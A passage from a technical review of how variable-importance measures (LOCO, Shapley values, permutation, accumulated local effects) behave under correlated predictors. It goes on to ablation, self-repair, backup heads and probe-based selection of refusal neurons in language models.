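| LOCO | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.061 | 0.18 |
| Permutation | 0.320 | 0.18 |
| Shapley | 0.304 | 0.09 |

Permutation ranks $X_1$ above $X_3$, while LOCO ranks it below. Both orders are defensible, since changing $X_1$ alone moves the prediction more than changing $X_3$ does, but removing $X_1$ worsens the predictions less. LOCO scores for single predictors also don't show how much $X_1$ and $X_2$ matter together. The score for dropping both is 0.608, twenty times the score for dropping either one.

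### Importance in the population, in a model, and as a cause

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, distinguish three meanings of importance. Population importance concerns the process that generated the data, for example how much the best prediction of the outcome depends on age. Algorithmic importance concerns one fitted model, for example how much age affected its output. Causal importance is counterfactual, for example how Mary's outcome would have differed if she had been five years younger.

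Analysts often compute algorithmic importance and report it as population importance, as Williamson and Feng (2020) point out in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*. The difference matters most when variables are correlated. Two equally accurate models can use different variables from a correlated pair, so their algorithmic scores will differ even though the population is the same.

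Neither kind of importance establishes a cause, and a model can assign importance only to the variables it includes. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* uses an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie about scurvy among sailors. A regression of scurvy on citrus consumption alone would make citrus look decisive, but boiled citrus juice did not protect the sailors because boiling degrades vitamin C, which the regression leaves out.

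### Four cases

Verdinelli and Wasserman test LOCO and Shapley values on a simple linear model,

$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon$$

where every predictor has variance 1 and the question is how important $X_1$ is. In the first two cases only $X_1$ appears in the equation ($\gamma = 0$). In the last two, every predictor except $X_1$ appears ($\beta = 0$). The predictors are either independent or exact copies of each other.

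| Case | In the equation | Predictors | LOCO of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only $X_1$ | Independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| 2 | Only $X_1$ | Identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| 3 | All but $X_1$ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | All but $X_1$ | Identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

In case 2, LOCO is zero for the only predictor in the equation, and the Shapley value is close to zero when $d$ is large. In case 4, the Shapley value can be large for a predictor that the equation doesn't contain. Verdinelli and Wasserman call such effects correlation distortion.

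Their printed value for the last entry, $\gamma^2d^2$, can't be right, because the explained variance in case 4 is $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$ and $d$ identical predictors must share it equally. With ten predictors and $\gamma = 0.1$, the total is 0.81 and each share is 0.081, whereas the printed formula gives each predictor 1. The correction makes the distortion much smaller but doesn't remove it.

The criticism is also weakened by the fact that Cases 2 and 4 produce exactly the same data when $\beta = (d-1)\gamma$. Any measure of the population must then score them alike, as the corrected Shapley values do. Only someone who already knows the equation, such as an engineer inspecting a fitted model, can call one score right and the other wrong.

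### The Shapley axioms and their critics

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from a uniqueness theorem. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in squared error that the predictors in $S$ achieve together. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of sharing out $v$ satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the value of the full set.
- Symmetry: two predictors that add the same amount to every set get the same share.
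- Dummy: a predictor that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the value function is a sum of two others, so are the shares.

The dummy axiom applies to fewer predictors than it seems to. In case 4, $X_1$ adds nothing to a model that contains its copies but improves any model that lacks them, so it isn't a dummy and must get a share of the importance.

Verdinelli and Wasserman object that axioms for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game don't obviously apply to regression. With 20 predictors, $X_1$'s score is an average over 524,288 submodels. Most of these predict badly and nobody would use them, so it is unclear why $X_1$'s behavior in them should count. The objection is weaker when predictors may be missing in practice. A hospital that can't be sure which tests a patient will have had has reason to care how a measurement performs in smaller models.

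Some statisticians also doubt that importance scores should sum to the variance of the prediction. Suppose $Y = X_1X_2$, with independent predictors of mean 0 and variance 1. Dropping either predictor removes all predictive power, so LOCO is 1 for each, although the total variance is 1. The Shapley values are one half each, which satisfies efficiency but doesn't show that the prediction needs both predictors. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* gives another example, in which two predictors have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation. If the variances and coefficients are 1 and the correlation is −0.99, the predictions have a variance of only 0.02. Shares that sum to this variance must be about 0.01 each, even though raising either predictor by one unit moves the prediction by one unit.

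Their remaining complaints are practical. A LOCO score is the increase in squared error from dropping a predictor, but no single action corresponds to a Shapley value of 7.2. Shapley values also require far more computation.

### The case for sharing credit

Verdinelli and Wasserman were partly answering two earlier defenses of Shapley values. Williamson and Feng had argued that the four axioms "clearly address the issue of correlated features". If two collinear predictors each predict the outcome on their own, LOCO gives both zero and the Shapley value gives both the same positive score. Two zeros would be dangerous for someone deciding what to measure in a future study, because they could lead to dropping both predictors.

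Williamson and Feng also reduced the computation needed to estimate Shapley importance. They proved that an analyst with $n$ observations can estimate it at the best achievable rate by sampling a number of submodels proportional to $n$. Many of the draws repeat, so the analyst has to fit far fewer distinct models. The method still takes a lot of computation on large data sets, and Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that it can require thousands of refits.

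The other defense came from engineering, in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017). Iooss and Prieur studied numerical models of physical systems, where an analyst wants to know which uncertain inputs cause the uncertainty in the output. When a group of inputs contributes jointly through correlation and interaction, their Shapley effects divide that contribution among the inputs in the group. Iooss and Prieur assume that no one can change the variance of one input independently of the inputs correlated with it. The correlation is then part of the system, so a score that removed it would describe a system that doesn't exist.

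Both defenses show that Shapley values distribute shared signal among the variables that carry it. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree, but they argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because a variable's score still changes with the correlation even when the equation stays the same. They allow that Shapley values may be useful in computer experiments, where the user controls the distribution of the inputs. The disagreement is therefore about whether a variable's importance should depend on its correlation with other variables, which more data can't settle.

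### Taking the correlation out

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own. First, a score should be zero exactly when $\mu$ doesn't depend on the predictor $X_j$. Second, the score may depend on the distribution of $X_j$ and on that of the other predictors, but not on how $X_j$ is related to them. Third, in a linear model the score should equal $\beta_j^2$. They concede that the third axiom is debatable, and the second contradicts Iooss and Prieur's view of correlation.

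Decorrelated LOCO, from Verdinelli and Wasserman's *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), satisfies all three axioms. It is the value that LOCO would have taken if $X_j$ had been independent of the other predictors, with the relationship between predictors and outcome unchanged:

$$\text{dLOCO}_j = \frac{1}{\text{Var}(X_j)} \iint \big(\mu(x_j, x_{-j}) - \mu_0(x_{-j})\big)^2\, p(x_j)\,p(x_{-j})\,dx_j\,dx_{-j}$$

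Here $\mu_0(x_{-j})$ is the average of $\mu$ over all values of $X_j$, whether or not they are plausible alongside $x_{-j}$. (The 2021 version omits the division by the variance.) In the four cases the scores are $\beta^2$, $\beta^2$, 0 and 0.

Decorrelated LOCO is harder to estimate than LOCO. Under suitable smoothness conditions, errors in the fitted model affect LOCO only through their squares, so an error of 0.1 contributes about 0.01. The same error contributes roughly 0.1 to decorrelated LOCO. A correction exists, but it requires estimating the predictors' joint density, and that estimate is least reliable when the predictors are strongly correlated.

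The formula also averages over combinations of predictor values that hardly ever occur. In one simulation of 1,000 observations, $W$ was standard normal, $Z_1$ was $3W^2$ plus noise, and the outcome was $5W$ plus noise. When $W$ is near 2, $Z_1$ is near 12, but decorrelated LOCO also needs predictions for $W = 2$ with $Z_1 = 0$, where there are practically no data. The estimate came out far too low. Case 2 is even worse, because a confidence interval would be infinitely long. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer an infinite interval to a small Shapley value because it shows that the importance of $X_1$ can't be estimated, but they call the choice a matter of opinion.

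As a compromise, they recommend dividing LOCO by the part of $X_j$'s variance that the other predictors don't explain. In the three-predictor regression, this gives $0.030/0.19 = 0.16$ for $X_1$, which is the square of its coefficient. The normalized score uses only combinations of predictor values that occur in the data. Correlation between predictors doesn't distort it in linear models, but can in others. If one predictor is an exact copy of another, the score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

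Even a well-defined importance measure can be estimated inaccurately. When Verdinelli and Wasserman estimated normalized LOCO with standard random forests, the estimates fell further below the constant true value as correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first, then a forest to the residuals, largely fixed this.

### What happens when a model sees impossible data

Permutation importance also relies on predictions for combinations of inputs that don't occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the importance score then depends on the model's predictions for them, which the training data doesn't constrain.

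To measure the effect on rankings, they simulated an outcome from ten predictors with known coefficients. The first five had a coefficient of 1, and the largest two were 1.2 and 1.5. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked both above the other three predictors with a coefficient of 1, and frequently above the one with 1.2. Linear regression also has to extrapolate, but it kept the correct order because the true relationship was linear, which made its extrapolations accurate.

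A smaller simulation helps explain the inflation for forests. The outcome depended only on $X_1$, but $X_2$ was correlated with $X_1$. The forest learned this relationship well where there were data. No observations combined a high $X_1$ with a low $X_2$, so each tree predicted the average from a nearby region that did have data, and both predictors affected which region it used. Shuffling $X_2$ created such combinations and changed the predictions, so $X_2$ scored as important even though it was irrelevant to the outcome. Neural networks had a different problem, which was that their predictions outside the data varied widely from one training run to the next.

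The errors can be very large on real data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house prices. Ordinary permutation ranked ZN, a zoning variable, as the most important predictor, with a score of about 220, while the variance of the prices is about 84. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, ZN's score fell to 0.72 by one method and to 54 by another.

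Shapley values have the same problem when software fills in missing predictors instead of refitting the model, as the popular SHAP method does. To compute the SHAP score of the property tax variable for one house valued at $8,800, the method used a predicted price of about −$1 million. Refitting every submodel avoids such predictions but has the drawback already described.

For a perfect model, Borgonovo and colleagues also equate conditional permutation importance with twice LOCO, and ordinary permutation importance with twice decorrelated LOCO (in the version without the division). The equation for conditional permutation is general, but the one for ordinary permutation, which holds for additive models, can fail when correlated predictors interact. For example, if $Y = X_1X_2$ and the predictors are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance is 3.62 and twice decorrelated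 LOCO is 2.

### Why conditional permutation scores correlated predictors low

Keeping the shuffled data plausible solves the extrapolation problem but brings back LOCO's problem. If $X_2$ nearly determines $X_1$, every plausible replacement for $X_1$ is close to the original value, so the prediction hardly changes. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that, in their ten-predictor example, the true conditional importance of $X_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as its correlation with $X_2$ rises from 0 to 0.9. $X_1$ then ranks below a predictor with half its coefficient, which scores about 0.04.

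Hooker and Mentch accept that avoiding extrapolation can mean underrating a predictor the model relies on. They recommend conditional permutation, dropping the predictor and refitting, or shuffling it and retraining, and they show that in linear models the three give essentially the same scores, apart from a factor of two. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* disagrees, arguing that underrating such a predictor is just as serious as extrapolating. In Hooker and Mentch's data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation and low after retraining. Which rank is misleading depends on whether one wants to know how the original forest uses temperature or how well a forest could predict rentals without it.

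At moderate correlations the choice may be less stark. Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, tested a measure that uses knockoffs, synthetic copies of predictors that keep the same correlations with the other predictors. For two normally distributed predictors with a positive correlation $\rho$, they proved that the correlation between a predictor and its own knockoff is

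$$\text{cor}(X_1, \tilde X_1) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \rho \le 0.5 \\ 2\rho - 1 & \text{if } \rho > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

When $\rho$ is at most 0.5, swapping in the knockoff therefore replaces $X_1$ with a value unrelated to the original while keeping the pair plausible. In the simulations with a correctly specified linear model, the rankings were right in that range and too low above it. At $\rho = 0.9$, the knockoff has a correlation of 0.8 with the original, so the swap changes little. With a random forest, the rankings were too high even when $\rho$ was below 0.5.

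### The size of the correlated group

Correlation can lower ordinary permutation scores as well, even without extrapolation error. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved that in an additive model a predictor's permutation importance is twice the variance of its own term in the equation. They then considered $p$ standardized predictors that all have correlation $c$ with each other and covariance $\tau$ with the outcome. For each of them,

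$$I = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1-c+pc}\right)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, the score is 0.44 in a group of two and 0.03 in a group of ten. This is consistent with the finding that permutation returns the squared coefficient whatever the correlation. Gregorutti and colleagues hold each predictor's relationship with the outcome fixed, so its coefficient shrinks as the group grows. Ten variables that record the same signal can therefore each rank below a single variable that records a weaker one.

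Removing a predictor can then change the ranking of those that remain. In one example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two predictors have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and four independent predictors have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. The formula gives each member of the pair a score of 0.27 and each independent predictor a score of 0.72. Removing one member of the pair raises the other's score to 0.98, which moves it to first place. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore advise recomputing the scores after every removal. In their simulations, this generally found small, accurate models more efficiently than working down a fixed list.

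Scoring correlated predictors as a group is another way to avoid mistaking redundancy for irrelevance. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one predictor, adding the most correlated of the others one at a time, and plotting LOCO for the growing group. A single predictor's score can be near zero in either case, but a steep rise from near zero as the group grows indicates redundancy.

### Two recent proposals

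*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) tries to avoid both extrapolation and compensation. It divides the range of $X_j$ into short intervals. For each observation, it moves $X_j$ only from one end of its interval to the other and records how much the model's prediction changes. It then adds up these changes along paths through the data to get a collection of curves that show how the prediction responds to $X_j$. The importance score is the variance of those curves.

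No step moves an observation far from where it began, so the model rarely has to predict for impossible inputs. If the model is additive in $X_j$, the score is the variance of that predictor's own term, regardless of how the predictors are correlated. A predictor absent from the model scores zero. In tests of the proposal, its rankings agreed closely with those from ordinary permutation when the model extrapolated well, and were more reliable when it extrapolated badly.

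Small steps don't guarantee correct results, though. Borgonovo and colleagues built two simpler indices from local effects, and one of them gave wrong values and a wrong ranking in the ten-predictor example. The path-based score also describes only the fitted function. It can't show that the analyst could drop a predictor without losing accuracy, and it isn't designed to.

Du and colleagues, by contrast, try to improve how credit is shared. Their disentangled feature importance extends relative weights to nonlinear models by using counterparts of the predictors that are independent, not just uncorrelated. When the predictors are normally distributed and the model is linear, the two measures are the same.

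The result depends on how the analyst constructs the independent variables. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical, one construction from Du and colleagues gives each the full explained variance, while relative weights give each one half of it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a family of measures and that changing the construction changes the quantity they estimate.

### Choosing the question first

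Wasserman co-wrote both the 2023 critique, which recommends normalized LOCO for general use, and the 2025 proposal, which argues that the right definition depends on the goal. Most statisticians could probably accept the second position. Liang and colleagues conclude that there is "no free lunch" under high correlation, and even Verdinelli and Wasserman, who favor normalized LOCO, grant that no measure is perfect. A score can't be insensitive to correlation and also reflect what an analyst would lose by dropping a predictor, because that loss depends on the correlation.

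Suppose a hospital predicts mortality from many measurements, including two nearly identical blood tests. If it wants to save money by cancelling one test, LOCO is the right measure, and a score near zero for each is correct. Before cancelling both, it needs to compute LOCO for the pair. If it wants to know which test its current software responds to, it should use permutation or accumulated local effects, after checking how the software behaves when the two results disagree. If it wants to report how much of the predictable variation the blood tests account for alongside age and blood pressure, Shapley values give shares that add up. None of these scores can show whether lowering the measured substance would save lives without causal assumptions or an experiment.

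## Does the problem of correlated predictors carry over to neural networks?

Much of the problem that statisticians have with correlated predictors also arises in neural networks, though in other forms. Part of it does not, because ablating an attention head leaves the network's weights unchanged. When a hospital cancels one of two nearly identical blood tests, by contrast, it can refit its mortality model to use the remaining test in place of both.

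The analogy treats components as predictors, the behavior metric as the outcome and the value function as $R^2$. Statisticians sometimes can't tell which equation produced their data, as in two of the four cases in Verdinelli and Wasserman. With a network, a researcher can read the equation from the weights and change one activation without changing the others.

### Correlated activations

Suppose two heads have activations $a$ and $b$ that are always equal, 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and the logit gap is $0.5a + 0.5b$. Setting either head to zero on a harmful prompt lowers the gap from 1 to 0.5, so ablation gives each head a score of 0.5. If an analyst instead fits a regression that predicts the gap from both activations, then drops $b$ and refits, the coefficient of $a$ becomes 1 and the predictions stay perfect. The same happens if the analyst drops $a$, so LOCO gives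 both heads a score of zero.

The same holds for any number of components whose effects add. If the metric is $\sum_j \beta_j a_j$ and the activations are standardized, replacing $a_j$ with its average changes the metric by $\beta_j a_j$. The mean square of that change is $\beta_j^2$, however correlated the activations are. This is the score that Verdinelli and Wasserman want for a linear model, whereas LOCO shrinks as the correlations grow. Correlation alone therefore doesn't lower a component's ablation score.

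The problem of extrapolation does carry over. If two heads are always active together, ablating one creates a state that no prompt produces, much as shuffling a column of data produced pregnant men. The later layers never encountered that state in training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that some apparent responses to ablation may be uninteresting side effects of putting the model in such a state.

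### Redundancy and synergy

Redundancy does hide a component's importance. Suppose again that two heads, A and B, are backups for each other, and that their refusal signal is 1.0 whether one or both are active. A third head, C, adds 0.3 regardless of the others, for a total of 1.3. Ablating A or B alone doesn't change the total, while ablating C lowers it by 0.3. If a researcher instead starts with all three heads off and turns on just one, A gives 1.0, B gives 1.0, and C gives 0.3. A's Shapley value is 0.5, because A adds 1.0 in the half of the orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other half.

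In a second model, heads D and E produce a signal worth 1 only when both are active. Ablating either head reduces this value by 1, and restoring just one when both are ablated adds nothing. The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the heads, and the second head always adds the full 1, so each head again gets 0.5.

| Heads | Single ablation | Restoring one head | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
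| A and B (either is enough) | 0 each | 1 each | 0.5 each |
| C (adds 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D and E (both needed) | 1 each | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| Two heads that add 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

In the first model, ablation ranks C first and restoration ranks it last, so their rank correlation is −1. Pruning the two heads with the lowest ablation scores would remove A and B and lose 1.0 of the 1.3, although each head scored zero. The Shapley ranking avoids that mistake, but it gives the same 0.5 to a redundant head, a synergistic head and a head that simply adds 0.5. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that Shapley values amount to an additive approximation of the value function, and here the approximation is identical for all three pairs. Both redundancy and synergy occur in trained networks. Joint ablation has exposed redundant heads in toy models, and researchers have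 measured synergy among ten GPT-2 heads.

The gap between the ablation and restoration scores measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the interaction. For component $j$ it is

$$\text{INT}_j = Y(\text{all}) - Y(\text{all but } j) - Y(\text{only } j) + Y(\text{none})$$

where $Y$ is the metric with the named components active. This gives −1 for A, 0 for C and +1 for D. In their experiments a component that is "off" takes its value from a run on a contrasting prompt.

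The two rankings can agree or differ widely on real tasks, depending on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between ablation and restoration scores was 0.996 when the paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On two tasks with less similar pairs, it was about 0.51 in GPT-2 small, 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't be large if changing the prompt moves the component or the rest of the model only slightly, or if the later computation is nearly linear between the two states. Harmful and harmless requests usually differ by more than whether one word is singular or plural, so the correlation for refusal is probably closer to the low end of this range.

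Both rankings missed some important heads. In GPT-2 small, ablation scored known backup heads too low, while restoration gave scores near zero to early heads that work only in combination with others. The scores of individual heads also failed to predict the effect of removing a set of heads. On one task, ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating only the 26 heads known to perform it.

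### Probe weights as importance scores

The regression problem returns in full when researchers fit a regression to activations and read its coefficients as importance. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, rank safety neurons this way. For each prompt they take a neuron's highest activation over all tokens, $h_i$. In each layer they then train a linear probe, here a logistic regression that predicts whether the prompt is harmful:

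$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i h_i + b\Big)$$

They convert the weights $w_i$ to z-scores within the layer and select neurons with positive weights and z-scores above 3. They then strengthen refusal by training only these neurons, and neurons that respond to similar prompts share an update.

If two neurons have identical activations, the probe's predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. Suppose one of them would need a weight of 4 alone. With its copy present, weights of 4 and 0 predict exactly as well as 2 and 2. The common penalty on squared weights makes both weights 2, and a third neuron with a weight of 3 then ranks above both. Without a penalty, gradient descent moves the two weights by equal amounts, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Suppressors are also a problem, because a neuron that is more active on harmful prompts can still get a negative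 weight, as a predictor in Shabuz and Garthwaite's simulation did, and the selection rule would then discard it.

Behrouzi and colleagues don't test how correlated neurons affect the scores, but the neurons they selected changed with the probe's random seed. The average Jaccard overlap between seeds was 76.8% across ten models. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 63.3%, which means that two lists of equal length would share about 78% of their neurons. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the variation to neurons that are redundant or close to the threshold. A probe that split weight between neurons carrying the same signal would produce both. Changing the source of the harmful prompts affected the selection less, with an average overlap of 90.2%.

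Even a perfectly stable probe ranking wouldn't establish whether the model uses the neurons, because the probe predicts the prompt's label, not the model's refusal. Training the selected neurons cut the average jailbreak success rate from 44.5% to 1.1%, so they are evidently good neurons to train, but this doesn't establish that the original model relied on them to refuse. Raising the selection threshold from 3 to 4 increased the success rate to 3.7%, and lowering it to 2 reduced the rate to 0.54%. The stricter threshold may have discarded useful neurons that shared their probe weight with copies, or the method may work better when it trains more neurons.

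### Credit along a causal chain

A regression treats all its predictors as inputs to one equation, but an early head in a network acts partly through later heads. Suppose head F detects a harmful request, and a later head G reads F's signal and writes a refusal signal of size 1. Ablating F removes G's signal, so F scores 1. Ablating G removes the same signal, so G also scores 1, and the scores total 2 for an effect of size 1. Restoration double-counts in the same way. In a run without either signal, restoring F reactivates G, so F scores 1, and restoring G's output directly also gives 1.

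*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a component's total effect and its direct effect, either of which such scores can measure. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes every change that spreads through later layers. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep their original values. The direct effect is 0 for F and 1 for G. Apart from a normalization step, direct effects add up to the final logit. But a ranking by direct effect would put heads that recognize harm at the bottom, however much refusal depends on them.

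The same question came up in regression with motivation and hours of study, where the analyst might not know which one caused the other. A researcher always knows the order of a network's layers, but still has to decide how to divide the credit. Total effects are more useful for finding where a signal starts, and direct effects for finding where it reaches the output.

Later components can also cancel earlier ones. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component P adds $x$ to a logit, and a later component N, which reads P's output, adds $-0.7x$. P's direct effect is $x$, but ablating P also removes N's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

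Cancellation seems to be routine in many models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would be exact opposition. If the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it, so the correction is a response to that output. A layer's direct effect can therefore include content that the next layer removes. GPT-2 and Phi models didn't show the pattern, which is a reason for caution because much of the evidence about ranking heads comes from GPT-2.

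### Self-repair

Ablation leaves the weights frozen, but later components still respond to the altered residual stream, and their responses can have much the same result as refitting a regression. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual-recall prompts. Ablating a layer usually did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done, although they had expected at least as much because ablation can also disrupt later layers. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer and made late MLPs lower the answer's logit less than before. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

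Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on general text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. This part of self-repair requires no backup component. They also argue that a few components matter so much more than the rest that partial repair will rarely hide them, though it can misrank borderline ones.

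Redundancy can also change as a model trains. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two heads in Pythia-14M, a very small model. At training step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one. By the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both. So a ranking from one checkpoint may be wrong for a later one.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

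Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for hidden backups by measuring each component twice. The researcher supplies a primary set $S$, the components already known to perform the task. The method ablates a candidate $u$ in the intact model, ablates it again after removing $S$, and scores how much its effect has grown:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

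Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. In the three-head example with A as the primary set, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 while C's stays at 0.3, so B gets a positive score and C gets zero.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores for single components of the intact model can't always distinguish a backup component from an irrelevant one. They construct a backup that affects the output only when the primary path is off, and an irrelevant component that never affects it. In the intact model, both have the same activation, a gradient of zero and an ablation effect of zero, so any score based on those three quantities is the same for both.

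In the main test, GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" with "Mary". An earlier study by Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified eight backup heads in addition to the three main heads that copy the right name. Ablating the three main heads lowered the logit margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' increased contribution had been keeping the margin up.

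They then tested how well different scores find the eight backup heads, measured by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Single ablation reached 0.603, and the best gradient method for the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after removing the main heads, without subtracting the original effect, reached 0.758. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, and four of its top eight heads were documented backups. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the probability fell to 0.40, so the method depends on which heads are missing. Normalization can't explain the result, because holding it fixed raised the probability to 0.983.

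Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output correlated with that of the main heads did almost as well, reaching 0.93 without any ablation. Correlation can evidently help to locate redundant components, though it doesn't itself hide them. The ranking was less useful for predicting the effect of removing heads. Gong and colleagues ablated each method's top eight heads together with the main heads and compared the effect on the margin with that of ablating the documented backups. The discrepancy was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 1.79 for the correlation ranking.

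The evidence beyond this task is weaker. In twelve further tests covering four kinds of heads, the scores correlated positively with directly measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.123. On a different task in eight other models, the heads the method selected did better than random ones at completing the known circuit in all eight, but they beat the next-best heads of the same type in only five.

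The method also depends on the primary set the researcher supplies. In the three-head example, A and B both score zero under single ablation, so an ablation ranking would give no reason to remove A first. Direct effects or restoration scores could provide one.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation already oppose the main signal in the intact model, as N opposes P. On their account, ablation removes what these components were responding to, and self-repair doesn't involve anything switching on.

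To test this, they varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each one Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to values between their activation on a statement and their activation on its false or true counterpart. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the neurons alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. For each later unit $r$ they measured its contribution to the correct answer and fitted a line,

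$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A backup that switches on should contribute nothing new until the signal is weak enough, and then contribute more. A unit that opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength, which the paper calls a counterweight, gives a straight line with a negative slope.

Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±0.5 with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights, so at least some of the "backups" there may not be backups. Gong and colleagues found that the backups responded more strongly as more of the main heads were removed, which also fits this account.

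The test is good evidence for a gradual response, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit just as well as a line. Most of their results come from one task with a one-word answer. They also chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

The meaning of a low ablation score depends on this distinction. Suppose a head adds 1 and its ablation score is 0.3. If a counterweight subtracts 0.7 in response to the head, the head's net contribution to the intact model is 0.3, and ablation measures it correctly. If a backup instead adds 0.7 only when the head is ablated, the head was contributing the full 1, and ablation understates it. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by checking the later component's direct effect before the ablation, which is −0.7 for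 the counterweight and 0 for the backup.

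## What do magnitude, activation and gradient scores measure?

Ablation takes a separate run of the model for every component and every prompt. That is practical for a thousand attention heads but not for individual neurons. If each neuron counts separately at each token, a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion of them, according to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). Magnitude and attribution measures need much less compute because they don't remove any components.

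### The size of weights and activations

The cheapest score is the size of a component's weights. For a neuron row, row $i$ of a weight matrix $W$, it is

$$M_i = \sqrt{\sum_j W_{ij}^2}$$

Magnitude scores are computed without prompts, so they give the same ranking for refusal as for arithmetic. They also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In most current models, an MLP neuron's activation is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear term, which is then multiplied by the neuron's output weights. Multiplying the linear term's weights by ten and dividing the output weights by ten leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but makes the score of the linear term's row ten times higher.

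Wanda, a pruning method from Mingjie Sun and colleagues, multiplies each weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j over all tokens in some sample text. A weight of 0.1 on an input of typical size 50 contributes about 5, while a weight of 1 on an input of size 1 contributes 1, so magnitude alone ranks them in the wrong order. Wanda compares weights only within a row, so it doesn't rank the rows themselves. Summing the scores in each row gives such a ranking but brings back the scale problem, because the rescaled neuron's row again scores ten times higher. Using harmful prompts as the sample text adapts the scores to those inputs, but the formula contains no measure of refusal.

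Activation scores drop the weights and average the size of the component's output over $n$ inputs:

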